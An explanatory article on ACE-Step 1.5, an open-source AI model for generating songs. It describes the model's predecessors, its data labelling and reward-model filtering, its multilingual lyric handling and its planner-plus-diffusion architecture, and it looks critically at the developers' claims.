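# ACE-Step 1.5, the open-source music model released in early 2026

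## AI song generators up to 2025 and the first ACE-Step

ACE-Step 1.5 is an AI model that generates complete songs, including vocals. Its developers are ACE Studio, which makes singing-voice software, and StepFun, a Chinese developer of large language models. They released it around the start of February 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the software. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *ACE-Step 1.5* that it handles lyrics in more than 50 languages and runs on a home computer with under 4 GB of graphics memory. Much of its design addresses faults in its predecessor, ACE-Step 1.0, which the same two companies released in 2025.

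A song generator takes a description of the style ("slow jazz ballad, female voice, brushed drums") and usually lyrics, with labels that mark verse and chorus. Some systems also accept a recording to guide the new song's voice, melody or general sound. The output is an audio file with the singer and the band already mixed. Researchers call everything that steers the result *conditioning*. A genre applies to the whole song, while a chord or a line of lyrics applies only at a particular moment. Lyrics are harder to get right because the words must be sung on time, in order and intelligibly for several minutes.

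### Two ways to generate a song

Digital sound is a list of numbers. At CD quality, each stereo channel has 44,100 per second, so a four-minute song has about 21 million. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains that most systems therefore work on a much shorter description of the sound. A network called the encoder compresses a recording, and a second network, the decoder, turns the compressed version back into audio. Together they form an autoencoder, most commonly a variational autoencoder (VAE), which engineers train on real recordings until the output resembles the input. The compressed version is called a *latent*. The part of the system that generates music handles only latents, so the decoder limits how good the final song can sound.

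In one family of systems, the encoder also rounds its output to entries in a fixed vocabulary, which turns music into a string of whole-number tokens. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can then generate music much as it generates text. It computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. The probability of a whole piece is the product of p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t. The drawback is that generation takes many sequential steps. Modrzejewski and colleagues count 200 tokens for each second of music in MusicGen, an instrumental model of this type from 2023. Even though MusicGen predicts several tokens at a time, it needs about 1,500 steps to generate half a minute of music.

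Diffusion models start from random noise in the shape of a latent for the entire piece and clean it up over a few dozen passes. ACE-Step uses a close relative called flow matching. During training, the computer blends a real latent h with noise ε in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

y = (1 − t)·ε + t·h

The network receives only the blend, the value of t and the conditioning, and learns to predict h − ε, the direction from the noise to the music. To make a new song, the program starts with pure noise at t = 0 and takes small steps in the predicted direction until t reaches 1. The network is usually a diffusion transformer, or DiT. A longer song requires more computation per step but no more steps, which is the main reason the method is fast.

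In *ACE-Step*, the paper on version 1.0, Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave the usual assessment that language models follow lyrics well but are slow and produce structural glitches, while diffusion models are fast but tend to lose coherence over a whole song. They were introducing their own diffusion model, and such comparisons nearly always involve systems that also differ in size and training data.

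In *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025) compared the two kinds of model more fairly by training both from scratch on the same 20,000 hours of music, with near-identical networks of 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The token models produced slightly better quality and followed timed instructions, such as chord changes, more closely. Flow matching filled gaps in existing recordings more smoothly. It was also faster, except when one processor made 64 or more clips of up to 20 seconds at once, which matters mainly to companies serving many users. The test did not cover lyrics, the hardest problem for song generators.

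### Closed services and open models

Suno and Udio, the best-known song generators of 2025, are closed services. A customer types a request, and the company's servers send back a song. Both companies launched full-song generation without publishing a technical report, so outsiders could not study or change their systems.

With an *open-weights* model, the developers publish the parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download and run, though they may keep the training data private. The main practical limit is then the memory, or VRAM, on the user's graphics card. A parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 3.5 billion parameters needs about 7 GB for the weights alone. Users can also adapt the model with little computation by training a LoRA, a small add-on, on a few examples. The LoRA shifts the model towards, say, one singer's style without changing the original weights.

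YuE, a language-model system released on 28 January 2025 by a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research collective MAP, was the first open model to come near the commercial services. According to the paper *YuE* (2025), the words came out garbled with ordinary tokens wherever the accompaniment drowned out the singer, so the group had the model write two tokens for each instant, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment. When all the lyrics were placed at the start, the model began to follow them less closely after about 3,000 tokens, or half a minute of two-track music, and stopped following them past 6,000. The group therefore fed in the lyrics section by section, each just before its music.

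Forty researchers, seven of them trained musicians, compared full songs in blind pairs. They rated YuE above the Chinese service Hailuo, about equal to Udio and another Chinese service, Tiangong, and below Suno V4. YuE was weak in the acoustic quality of its voices and instruments, which YuE's developers attributed to its audio tokens.

DiffRhythm followed in March from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China. *DiffRhythm* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that used flow matching on latents to produce a song of 4 minutes 45 seconds in about ten seconds. This model also needed extra help with lyrics. Each line comes with a start time, and the program places the line's speech sounds at that point before generation begins. When the team left this step out, the singing became unintelligible. Gong and colleagues later suggested that this fixed placement makes the vocals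 sound stiff against the music. DiffRhythm took its style from a short audio clip, not a written description, and Ning and colleagues had not explored editing part of a finished song.

Later work began to mix the two designs. *SongBloom* alternates between a language model that sketches the next stretch of a song and a diffusion process that fills in the sound. *DiffRhythm 2* (October 2025) generates a song one block at a time, using flow matching within each block. ACE-Step 1.0 was purely a diffusion model, but version 1.5 would combine a language model and a diffusion transformer in its own way.

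### ACE-Step 1.0

The five people who wrote the 1.0 paper all worked at ACE Studio. StepFun supplied the computing power and storage, and its staff ran the listening test. The paper's stated goal was a "stable diffusion moment for music", a reference to Stable Diffusion, the open image generator on which hobbyists and companies had built thousands of tools.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters. A ready-made text encoder from Google converts the style description into numbers, a second encoder handles the lyrics, and a third can derive a voice profile from ten seconds of unaccompanied singing. Their outputs guide a 24-layer diffusion transformer, which refines noise into a latent with roughly eleven frames per second. ACE-Step 1.0 uses a "linear" transformer, in which computation grows in proportion to the song's length. In an ordinary transformer, which compares every frame with every other,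 it grows with the square of the length. The decoder then turns the latent into a mel-spectrogram, a kind of picture of the sound, and a separate network called a vocoder converts that into a sound wave.

Gong and colleagues found that diffusion training alone did not get the model to sing the right words at the right time. They added a second training goal, which penalised mismatches between the activity in the transformer's eighth layer and the outputs of two existing networks, one trained on music (MERT) and one on speech in many languages (mHuBERT). In their trials, models without this guidance showed severe lyric misalignment, and removing it later in training undid some of the gain. In the last 100,000 steps, the team cut the speech component to a hundredth of its former weight because it was suppressing the instruments.

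According to its paper, ACE-Step 1.0 was trained on approximately 1.8 million unique pieces of music, about 100,000 hours in 19 languages, most of it in English. An automatic quality filter removed poor recordings and live performances. Training took about 264 hours on 120 Nvidia A100 processors and ended with fine-tuning on a selected 20,000 hours of music.

The table compares the three open models of early 2025. Gong and colleagues measured the speeds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A speed of 10× means the model generates ten seconds of music per second of computing.

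| Model | Design | Parameters | Training music | Longest stated song | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuE | Two language models | Up to 7 billion, plus 1 billion | 650,000 hours | 5 min | 0.083× |
| DiffRhythm | Flow matching | 1.1 billion | 60,000 hours | 4 min 45 s | 10.03× |
| ACE-Step 1.0 | Flow matching | 3.5 billion | 100,000 hours | 4 min | 15.63× |

At these rates, a four-minute song takes ACE-Step 1.0 about 15 seconds and YuE about 48 minutes, a gap too large for differences in test set-up to explain. ACE-Step's lead over DiffRhythm is much less certain. Ning and colleagues timed their original DiffRhythm model on the same type of card at about 27× real time, which would make it faster than ACE-Step 1.0. Gong and colleagues tested a later version, DiffRhythm 1.2, and do not explain the difference.

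The main evidence of ACE-Step 1.0's quality is a blind test in which 32 people, seven of them music professionals, rated it against Suno v3, Udio v1 and Hailuo. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 100, ACE-Step scored about 78 for musicality, 80 for sound quality and more for emotion and originality, while Suno v3 scored 70 to 75. These scores are hard to rely on because a co-developer ran the test, and it left out Suno V4, which the YuE group had already used in January. Udio v1 also scored below 15 on everything, although YuE's listeners had rated Udio about level with a model that clearly beat Hailuo. The YuE paper does not give the Udio version, so the two groups may have heard different systems. Gong and colleagues themselves placed ACE-Step more modestly, between Suno v3 and v3.5, based on "community feedback".

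An open diffusion model had the most to offer in editing. Users could "repaint" a passage by having the program add noise to that part alone and regenerate it, leaving the rest of the song unchanged. They could also change a few words of the lyrics while keeping the melody and voice. The team trained several add-ons to show that others could do the same, including a LoRA for rap, mainly in Chinese, and another add-on that turned lyrics into unaccompanied vocals.

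### The faults its developers named

The most obvious fault in ACE-Step 1.0 was its sound quality, which the developers traced to the mel-spectrogram. A spectrogram plots time along one axis and frequency along the other, and shows loudness as brightness. The mel version spaces its frequency bands roughly as the ear does, narrow for low notes and wide for high ones. It records how strong each frequency is but leaves out its phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle, which the vocoder then has to generate. In the 2026 paper, Gong and colleagues also blame the format for blurring short, sharp sounds such as plucked bass and percussion. The vocoder in 1.0 also limited the output to a single channel at 32,000 samples per second, a rate that cannot capture frequencies above 16,000 hertz.

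The ACE-Step 1.0 paper compared the model's autoencoder with DiffRhythm's, which works on the sound wave itself, by passing 20 existing songs through each. DiffRhythm's copies were closer to the originals on all three distance measures. The test involved no music generation, so the loss came from the sound format alone. The developers had tried wave-based autoencoders for 1.0, but heard persistent high-frequency artefacts in the vocals and ran out of time to fix them. Version 1.5 uses a wave-based autoencoder.

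The ACE-Step 1.0 paper also concedes that the model followed instructions loosely. Requested styles and lyrics did not always appear in the song, and quality varied so much between attempts that the paper compares using the model to "gacha", the lottery-style draws in Japanese mobile games. A user might have to generate a song several times to get one worth keeping. The 2026 paper says that 1.0's consistency with its prompts fell below professional standards.

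The remaining complaint was that 1.0 could not separate a finished recording into voice, drums and other tracks, or make a cover, meaning a new version of an existing song that keeps the tune and changes the performance. The 1.0 paper does describe add-ons that write a new instrumental part to fit a given recording, or a full backing for a given voice, but these create new tracks rather than extract them from an existing mix. The developers left separation and covers for the next version.

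## How the training songs were labelled, and how over 50 languages were covered

A song generator learns what words mean from the labels on its training music, which are the description and lyrics paired with each recording. A label only helps if it predicts something about the sound. If half the recordings tagged "cello" contain no cello, the network learns to give the word little weight, and a user who asks for a cello may not get one. Wrong lyrics do similar damage, because the network learns from them that singers often depart from the text.

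For version 1.0, Gong and colleagues labelled the training songs with several ready-made programs. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weights model from Alibaba that accepts audio as well as text, wrote the descriptions. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the singing, and the team matched its output to databases of published lyrics. Other tools estimated tempo, key and song sections. The developers said transcription errors and uncredited backing vocals were among the reasons that lyrics and audio were hard to align. For version 1.5, they trained their own labelling models.

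### The captioner and the transcriber

Gong and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, annotate 5 million recordings. They call the result their "Golden Set", a term that usually implies human checking, though they mention none. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on Gemini's annotations to make two specialised models, ACE-Captioner, which describes the music, and ACE-Transcriber, which writes down the lyrics.

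The sample caption ACE-Step published with the captioner is about 75 words long. It describes a melancholic indie folk song from its sparse opening, through a chorus with layered harmonies, to a key change in the bridge. In ACE-Step's example, the transcriber's output starts with a language code, followed by the lyrics under headings such as "Verse 1" or "Intro - Acoustic Guitar". Users of the finished model mark up their own lyrics in much the same way.

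Qwen2.5-Omni comes in two sizes, and the technical paper does not specify which one the team used. A developer adapting ACE-Step 1.5 for Apple computers raised this in *Please add a LICENSE file to the weights repo*, because only the smaller version's licence rules out commercial use. The instructions for both labelling models refer users to the larger version, which suggests that the team started from it.

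### Catching captions that are almost right

This kind of fine-tuning teaches the captioner to write what Gemini would probably have written, so it can learn to mention soft strings in every folk ballad, whether or not the recording has any. To discourage this, the team trained *reward models*, networks that score how well a text matches a recording.

The training material for these was 4 million contrasting pairs. The team made wrong captions by changing a detail, such as an instrument or a mood, and made additional correct ones by rewording. For the folk song above, the captions might look like this:

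- **Correct:** A melancholic indie folk track with fingerpicked acoustic guitar and a breathy vocal.
- **Corrupted:** A melancholic indie folk track with fingerpicked banjo and a breathy vocal.
- **Reworded:** A sad, quiet folk song in which an airy voice sings over softly plucked acoustic guitar.

The corrupted caption differs from the correct one by a couple of words, while the reworded caption has a different sentence structure and many different words. A network that scored captions by their wording alone would rank the corrupted one above the reworded one. To score all three correctly, the network has to detect which instrument is playing.

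The team then improved the captioner with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training shifts it towards those that score well. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The captioner writes a group of captions for the same recording, and the reward model gives each a score r. GRPO converts each score into an "advantage" relative to the group:

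Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four captions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the first two captions more likely and the last two less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one update. Comparing captions within a group matters because some music is harder to describe. A score of 0.5 might be excellent for a dense orchestral piece but poor for a piano solo.

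ACE-Step claims that the resulting captioner describes music more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model trained on Gemini's captions can surpass Gemini this way, since the reward models supply information that imitation alone does not. But the paper gives no score and doesn't describe the test. The reward models are likely to be best at detecting the kinds of error the team planted. If Gemini misnamed an obscure genre, the wrong name may well have ended up in the captions treated as correct.

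Gong and colleagues ran the finished labelling models over the whole collection of 27 million samples, which covered more than 2,000 musical styles. The reward models then scored how well each text matched its audio, and the team discarded the poor matches to remove noise that can lead to *mode collapse*, where a model produces much the same music whatever the request. They do not report how many samples they discarded. They later used their own reward models to score ACE-Step 1.5 against its rivals on style and lyrics, so any blind spot in the labelling could also affect those scores.

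The collection has 15 times as many items as the 1.8 million pieces used to train version 1.0. The amount of music may have grown by less, because a "sample" need not be a whole song and the paper gives no total in hours. The paper also doesn't identify where the recordings came from.

### Short prompts and three phases of training

Few users will write a 75-word description, and a model trained only on long captions might respond badly to a prompt like "indie folk". The team therefore had Qwen3-30B-A3B, another Alibaba language model, rewrite the captions in forms ranging from a single style keyword to a short summary. The folk song might then appear in training under its full caption, as "melancholic indie folk, acoustic guitar, breathy vocals", or just as "indie folk".

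Gong writes in *ACE-Step 1.5 Ultimate Guide (Must Read)* that the model accepts single words, lists of tags and full sentences, and that the choice of format matters little but the amount of detail does. Gong recommends "sad piano ballad with female breathy vocal" over "a sad song" because the model fills in whatever the user leaves out. The guide also lists bias in the annotations as one reason a song may not match what the user had in mind.

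The developers also made 30-second clips as examples for copying the *timbre*, or sound colour, of a reference recording. They isolated voices and instruments from recordings, joined the pieces and cut them to length, repeating material where a clip was too short.

Training then went through three phases, with less music and stricter selection each time.

| Phase | Samples | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
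| Foundation pre-training | About 20 million | A broad range of music paired with text | Learn how music sounds and how words relate to it |
| Omni-task fine-tuning | 17 million | The better half of the samples, plus 6 million separated tracks | Learn editing tasks |
| High-quality fine-tuning | 2 million | High-scoring samples from across the musical range | Follow descriptions and lyrics closely |

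In the first phase the model worked from text alone, with silence in place of an input recording. The separated tracks of the second phase, such as a vocal or a drum part on its own, let it practise extracting one part from a mix or building a full arrangement around one part. (Half of 20 million plus 6 million makes 16 million, so the published totals do not quite add up. Rounding may be the reason.)

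For the last phase, the team chose 2 million samples by stratified selection, which picks high-scoring samples from separate groups, to keep the model from overfitting to the dominant kinds of music. If the reward models gave pop higher scores, taking the 2 million highest-scoring samples overall would have produced a mostly pop collection. The developers released the model from before this phase as "base" and the model from after it as "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning.

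### Spelling lyrics by sound

To sing a line, a model has to work out how the written words sound. An alphabet gives at least a rough guide to pronunciation, but Chinese characters give much less. The model has to learn their readings largely one by one from songs that contain them, and a rare character may appear in only a few.

Version 1.0 converted lyrics in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and other non-Roman scripts into a sound-based spelling. The developers had first tried the International Phonetic Alphabet, but found it impractical for users who wanted to edit their lyrics. For version 1.5, they converted a random 50% of the lyrics in non-Roman scripts during training and left the rest as written.

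One of the sample songs in Gong's guide opens with the line 月光洒在窗台上, "moonlight spills on the windowsill". In Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Roman letters, it becomes:

| 月 | 光 | 洒 | 在 | 窗 | 台 | 上 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yuè | guāng | sǎ | zài | chuāng | tái | shàng |
| moon | light | spill | at | window | sill | on |

The third character, 洒, is pronounced the same as 撒, "to scatter". Their computer codes don't indicate this, so a model given only characters must learn each pronunciation separately. In Pinyin both are written "sǎ", so a song with either character helps the model learn to sing that syllable. Pinyin also distinguishes between different readings of the same character, provided the conversion program has chosen correctly. For example, 乐 is "yuè" in the word for music but "lè" in the word for happy.

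Sounds can also carry over between languages. Japanese uses the character 月 for the moon too, but reads it as "tsuki" or "getsu", so the model can't learn from a Mandarin song how to sing it in Japanese. A spelling in Roman letters, such as "sa" or "tai", stands for similar sounds in both languages. Gong and colleagues report that this sharing significantly improved the pronunciation of rare words without adding symbols to the model's vocabulary, but they give no results for a model trained without it. Leaving half the lyrics in the original script presumably lets users still type ordinary Chinese or Japanese.

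### What "50+ languages" means

A February 2026 copy of the ACE-Step program code contains 50 language codes, plus one for "unknown".

| Region | Languages |
|---|---|
| Europe | Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Icelandic, Italian, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Serbian, Slovak, Spanish, Swedish, Ukrainian |
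| East and South-East Asia | Cantonese, Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese |
| South Asia | Bengali, Hindi, Nepali, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu |
| Middle East and Caucasus | Arabic, Azerbaijani, Hebrew, Persian, Turkish |
| Other | Haitian Creole, Latin, Swahili |

The list shows which languages the program accepts, not how well it sings in them. More than half of the languages normally use the Roman alphabet, so the conversion to sound-based spelling does not apply to their lyrics. For Icelandic or Swahili, the model depends mainly on how many songs in the language it was trained on and how accurate the transcripts of their lyrics were. The developers have not published either figure. ACE-Step describes the transcriber as covering more than 50 languages but names only 26. Smaller languages may therefore be disadvantaged by both fewer songs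 and worse transcripts.

The claim of "50+ languages" thus rests on the transcriber's stated language range, the mix of languages in the training music and the list of accepted language codes. Gong and colleagues also claim "strict adherence to prompts" across all these languages, but their launch tests used only Chinese and English. They list wider language support as future work.

The developers had been more open about the weaker languages of version 1.0, which covered 19. Gong and colleagues noted on its download page that the top ten languages performed best, and warned on their project page that less common ones might do worse because the training data was unbalanced. The launch announcement for 1.5 from ComfyUI, a free program for running image, video and audio models, also singles out ten languages as having "particularly strong support": English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish,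 German, French, Portuguese, Italian and Russian.

One user's listening test gave roughly similar results. *Multilingual AI covers*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that among about 200 songs generated in 12 languages, English, Mandarin, Japanese and Spanish were reliable. Korean, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi were good with occasional slips. Russian was in a third group, suitable only for drafts, with Arabic, Turkish, Polish, Dutch, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The faults in that group included blurred Russian consonants in fast songs and unreliable tones in Thai and Vietnamese, where the wrong tone can change a word's meaning.

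These rankings are one person's impressions, based on an average of about 17 songs per language. They cover 18 languages, but the writer tested only 12, so at least six of the placings are not based on any test songs. The writer attributes the differences to a separate phonetic model for each language, which does not appear in the developers' paper. For languages outside the 18, the writer reports results ranging from decent singing on simple prompts to plausible-sounding but unintelligible words, and advises users to test a language before committing to it.

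## How ACE-Step 1.5 turns a request into a song

To turn English lyrics into a four-minute synth-pop song, a user types a short description of the style, pastes in the lyrics with labels such as "Verse 1" and "Chorus", and sets the length to 240 seconds. In its standard set-up, ACE-Step 1.5 then runs three networks in turn. A language model, called the *planner*, writes a plan and a coarse sketch of the music. A diffusion transformer with about 2 billion parameters generates latents that follow the sketch, and a decoder turns those latents into sound.

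Gong added the planner because a text description leaves much open. Thousands of very different recordings would fit "nostalgic synth-pop with a female singer". A diffusion model that has only the text must work out the melody, the arrangement and the fine detail of the sound all at once. In ACE-Step 1.5, the planner's sketch already contains much of the melody and arrangement. The planner sketches the whole song before the diffusion transformer starts, whereas SongBloom alternates between sketching and filling in the sound.

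### The written plan

The planner is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that ACE-Step's developers trained further on music. They released it in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues trained it to begin with basic facts about the song, in a simple format of labelled lines called YAML. For the synth-pop song, the plan might look like this:

```yaml
bpm: 120
caption: Nostalgic synth-pop with bright analogue synths, a steady drum machine and a clear female vocal
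duration: 240
keyscale: A minor
language: en
timesignature: 4
```

These lines influence every token the planner writes after them. Once the text includes "bpm: 120", the planner is more likely to write a sketch at that tempo. The software also blocks any token that would break the format, such as a word where the tempo should be.

The planner fills in what the user left out. Here the user has set the length, but otherwise the planner would choose one to suit the lyrics. By default it also rewrites the user's description, so the diffusion transformer may receive a different caption from the one the user typed. ACE-Step's programming guide lists a setting to turn this off. A similar setting for rewriting lyrics is only "reserved for future use", so the lyrics stay as the user wrote them. Gong and colleagues say the plan also covers the song's structure, but the guide lists no separate field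 for it, so the structure presumably comes from the section labels in the lyrics.

The plan guides the music only approximately. For example, Gong says a request for 120 beats per minute may produce a song at 118 or 122. The software accepts tempos from 30 to 300, but Gong warns that the extremes are unreliable because few training songs had them. Rare keys may have no effect, and time signatures such as 5/4 and 7/8 work better in some styles than others.

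### A sketch in 1,200 numbers

Next, the planner writes the sketch as *audio codes*, which are whole numbers from 0 to 63,999. It writes five for each second of music, or 1,200 for the song. At 120 beats per minute in 4/4 time, a bar lasts two seconds and gets ten codes. A bar can hold sixteen sixteenth notes, so there aren't always enough codes for each note to have its own. According to Gong, the codes carry the melody, the choice of instruments and some of their timbre, but only implicitly. A musician can't read a tune from them, but could read one from the written scores that some later models use for planning.

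The planner learned this vocabulary from real recordings. A network called the tokenizer condenses five consecutive latent frames, a fifth of a second of music, into six numbers. It then applies *finite scalar quantisation* (FSQ), which limits each number to a fixed range and rounds it to the nearest of a few levels. In ACE-Step's configuration file, three of the numbers have eight levels and three have five. Each of the 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 possible combinations is one audio code.

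If d₁ to d₆ are the six levels, counted from zero, the usual way to number the combinations is:

code = d₁ + 8d₂ + 64d₃ + 512d₄ + 2,560d₅ + 12,800d₆

The code 10,695 in ACE-Step's programming guide equals 7 + (64 × 7) + (2,560 × 4), so its six levels are 7, 0, 7, 0, 4 and 0. The tokenizer learned during training what to store in these levels, and none of them stands for anything as simple as pitch or loudness. Older methods learn a list of typical patterns and replace each piece of sound with the closest one, which can leave much of the list unused. FSQ has no such list to learn, because the levels define the vocabulary.

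The rounding discards a lot of information. Each choice among 64,000 codes carries about 16 bits, so the sketch of the whole song takes up about 2.4 kilobytes, compared with about 46 megabytes for the finished song as uncompressed 16-bit stereo. The sketch's small size makes it practical to use a language model here. At 200 tokens per second, MusicGen would need 48,000 tokens for a song of this length, 40 times as many as the planner generates.

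### From the sketch to latents

The diffusion transformer works on latents with 25 frames per second and 64 values in each frame. For this song, it starts with 6,000 frames of random noise. Another small network, called the detokenizer, expands the 1,200 audio codes to 6,000 frames as well.

Each frame that enters the transformer has three parts of 64 values:

- **Target:** the noisy latent that the transformer is gradually turning into music.
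- **Source:** existing musical material to work from, which here is the planner's sketch.
- **Mask:** a marker for whether to generate this frame or keep what is in the source. For a new song, every frame is marked for generation.

The transformer then joins neighbouring frames in pairs, which turns 6,000 frames into 3,000 positions. This reduces the number of comparisons needed to compare every position with every other from 36 million to 9 million.

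Even 9 million comparisons are a lot to repeat in every layer, so only half of the 24 layers compare the whole song. In the odd-numbered layers, the transformer compares each position only with those up to 128 positions away, or about ten seconds of music, which takes fewer than a million comparisons. Gong and colleagues use these local layers for details such as the attack of a drum, and the global layers to keep rhythm and melody consistent across the song, so that a chorus at three minutes can match the one at one minute.

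The user's request reaches the transformer in three forms:

- **Caption:** a ready-made text encoder from Alibaba, with 0.6 billion parameters, converts the description into numbers.
- **Lyrics:** an eight-layer encoder processes the words and section labels, which describe how the song develops over time.
- **Timbre:** a four-layer encoder processes 30 seconds of a reference recording, if the user supplies one. The software takes ten seconds each from near the beginning, middle and end. The encoder's output guides the general sound of the voice, instruments and mix, but not the tune.

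The software joins the three results into one sequence. The transformer uses *cross-attention* to calculate, at every position in the music, how much weight to give each item in that sequence. In a well-aligned song, the weight shifts from one line of the lyrics to the next as the singing proceeds. Unlike DiffRhythm, ACE-Step 1.5 does not require the user to supply a start time for each line.

The caption and lyrics can also conflict. Gong's example is a caption for a classical violin solo combined with a lyric label for a distorted electric guitar solo. The model handles these conflicts badly, and Gong advises users to make the two agree.

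The synth-pop user has no reference recording, but the timbre encoder still needs an input, so ACE-Step gives it a stored latent that represents silence. Programmers adding the model to diffusers, a code library for running diffusion models, used zeros at first, and the model produced flat, droning sounds, according to diffusers' *Add ACE-Step pipeline for text-to-music generation*. Silence is not all zeros in this latent format, so the network was receiving an input unlike anything in its training.

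The transformer then refines the noise in steps, eight in the fast "turbo" variant and normally 50 in the others. The same request will usually produce a different song each time because the noise is different and the planner picks each code at random from the more probable candidates. To test the effect of one change, a user can fix the noise by entering a *seed*, a number that determines the random values.

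### From latents to stereo sound

The decoder turns the 6,000 latent frames into stereo sound with 48,000 samples per second in each channel. This rate can represent frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, which is above the limit of human hearing and well above the limit of version 1.0. Because the new autoencoder processes the sound wave directly, the system no longer needs a vocoder.

The table shows the same four minutes of music at each stage.

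| Form of the music | Per second | In 240 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Audio codes from the planner | 5 | 1,200 |
| Positions in the diffusion transformer | 12.5 | 3,000 |
| Latent frames | 25, with 64 values each | 6,000, with 384,000 values in total |
| Stereo sound | 48,000 samples in each of 2 channels | 23,040,000 values |

Gong and colleagues describe the autoencoder's compression as 1,920-fold, a figure that refers to steps in time. ACE-Step's settings for the autoencoder list five stages that shorten the recording by factors of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 10, which multiply to 1,920 and reduce 48,000 samples per second to 25 frames per second. Each frame holds 64 values, while each moment of stereo sound holds two, so the number of values per second falls from 96,000 to 1,600, a 60-fold reduction.

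The reduction in time steps makes the transformer's computation manageable, since it depends mainly on the number of positions. The 60-fold figure better reflects how much the autoencoder compresses the sound, and makes it less surprising that the result can still be close to the original.

The team adapted the autoencoder's configuration from SongBloom's and trained it for 600,000 steps on 120 Nvidia A100 processors. In the *adversarial* part of the training, a second network learned to distinguish real recordings from reconstructed ones, while the autoencoder learned to make them harder to tell apart. Training a variational autoencoder normally includes a penalty for latents that stray too far from a standard bell-shaped distribution. This keeps the latents orderly, which helps the model that later generates them, but it limits the detail they can hold. For the last 100,000 steps, the team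 removed the penalty and raised the weight of the adversarial part from 0.1 to 0.5 to sharpen the sound.

Gong and colleagues call the result "near-lossless" to the ear and report that it reconstructs music better than autoencoders based on mel-spectrograms, especially in vocal clarity and instrument separation. They don't publish the scores, but the claim is plausible because a wave-based autoencoder had already done better in their earlier comparison.

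### Six tasks from the same inputs

The source and mask inputs also let the model edit existing recordings. Suppose the user likes the finished song except for a chorus between 1:40 and 2:00. To *repaint* it, the software converts the song back into latents and replaces frames 2,500 to 3,000 of the source with silence. It sets the mask to 1 for that passage and 0 everywhere else. The transformer then generates the missing 20 seconds using the surrounding music as context, so the new chorus can keep the same singer and tempo.

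According to Gong, repainting works on passages of 3 to 90 seconds. The passage can also lie beyond the end of the song, so users can keep extending it. Gong calls this "infinite duration generation", but a single run is limited to ten minutes.

To make a *cover*, the software uses the tokenizer to reduce an existing song to audio codes, then puts them into the source input where the planner's sketch would otherwise go. The diffusion transformer can then generate the old tune in the style of a new caption, with new lyrics if the user wants. The rounding helps because it keeps much of the melody, rhythm and chords but little detail of the original voice or mix.

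Users can set how closely a cover follows the original, from 0 to 1. The documentation for DiffSynth-Studio, another program that runs the model, describes this setting as the share of refining steps that use the cover's codes. At 0.5, a turbo model would use them in four of its eight steps. ACE-Step's guide recommends 0.2 for transferring only the style.

The table lists all six tasks and which of the original February variants can do them.

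| Task | What goes into the source input | What the model generates | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-music | The planner's sketch, or silence | A new song | Base, SFT, turbo |
| Cover | An existing song, reduced to audio codes | The same tune in a new style | Base, SFT, turbo |
| Repaint | An existing song with a passage silenced | A replacement for the passage | Base, SFT, turbo |
| Extract | A full mix | One part, such as the vocals | Base |
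| Add a layer ("lego") | Existing music | One new part that fits it | Base |
| Complete | A single part or an unfinished arrangement | The missing accompaniment | Base |

Some of the six tasks also depend on a written instruction, though Gong and colleagues describe the tasks as differing in their source and mask. A user who supplies a full mix might want to extract its guitar or add another one, so ACE-Step's guide requires a sentence such as "Extract the vocals track from the audio". The user can name any of 12 parts: vocals, backing vocals, drums, bass, guitar, keyboard, percussion, strings, synth, effects, brass and woodwinds.

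All the 1.5 variants can make covers, which version 1.0 could not. Only base can extract parts, but it needs about 50 steps, and Gong and colleagues rate its music quality lowest, at "medium", against "high" for SFT and "very high" for turbo. The paper's description of one model for every task is therefore true only of base, while its headline speeds come from turbo.

The developers do not explain why SFT and turbo lost the other three tasks. One likely reason is that the final phase of the models' training focused on following captions and lyrics.

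The model extracts a part by generating a new recording rather than filtering the mix. The recording should match the singer in the mix, but small details may change. Gong and colleagues tested the quality of generated songs but published no measurements of how accurately the base model extracts parts from existing songs.

### Other uses of the planner

The planner can also work separately from the diffusion transformer. Gong and colleagues describe four modes:

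| Mode | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A request, with or without details | A plan and audio codes |
| Listener | The audio codes of a recording | A description, lyrics, tempo and key |
| Co-pilot | A one-line idea | A full description, lyrics and plan |
| Refiner | A rough description and lyrics | A fuller description, formatted lyrics and a plan |

The synth-pop user might use the refiner to tidy the lyrics before generating the song. Someone with no lyrics could start with the co-pilot and a line such as "a soft Bengali love song for a quiet evening", an example from ACE-Step's guide. The listener can describe a favourite recording, and the user can then reuse that description as a prompt. Gong cautions that these descriptions are imprecise, though usually right about the general direction.

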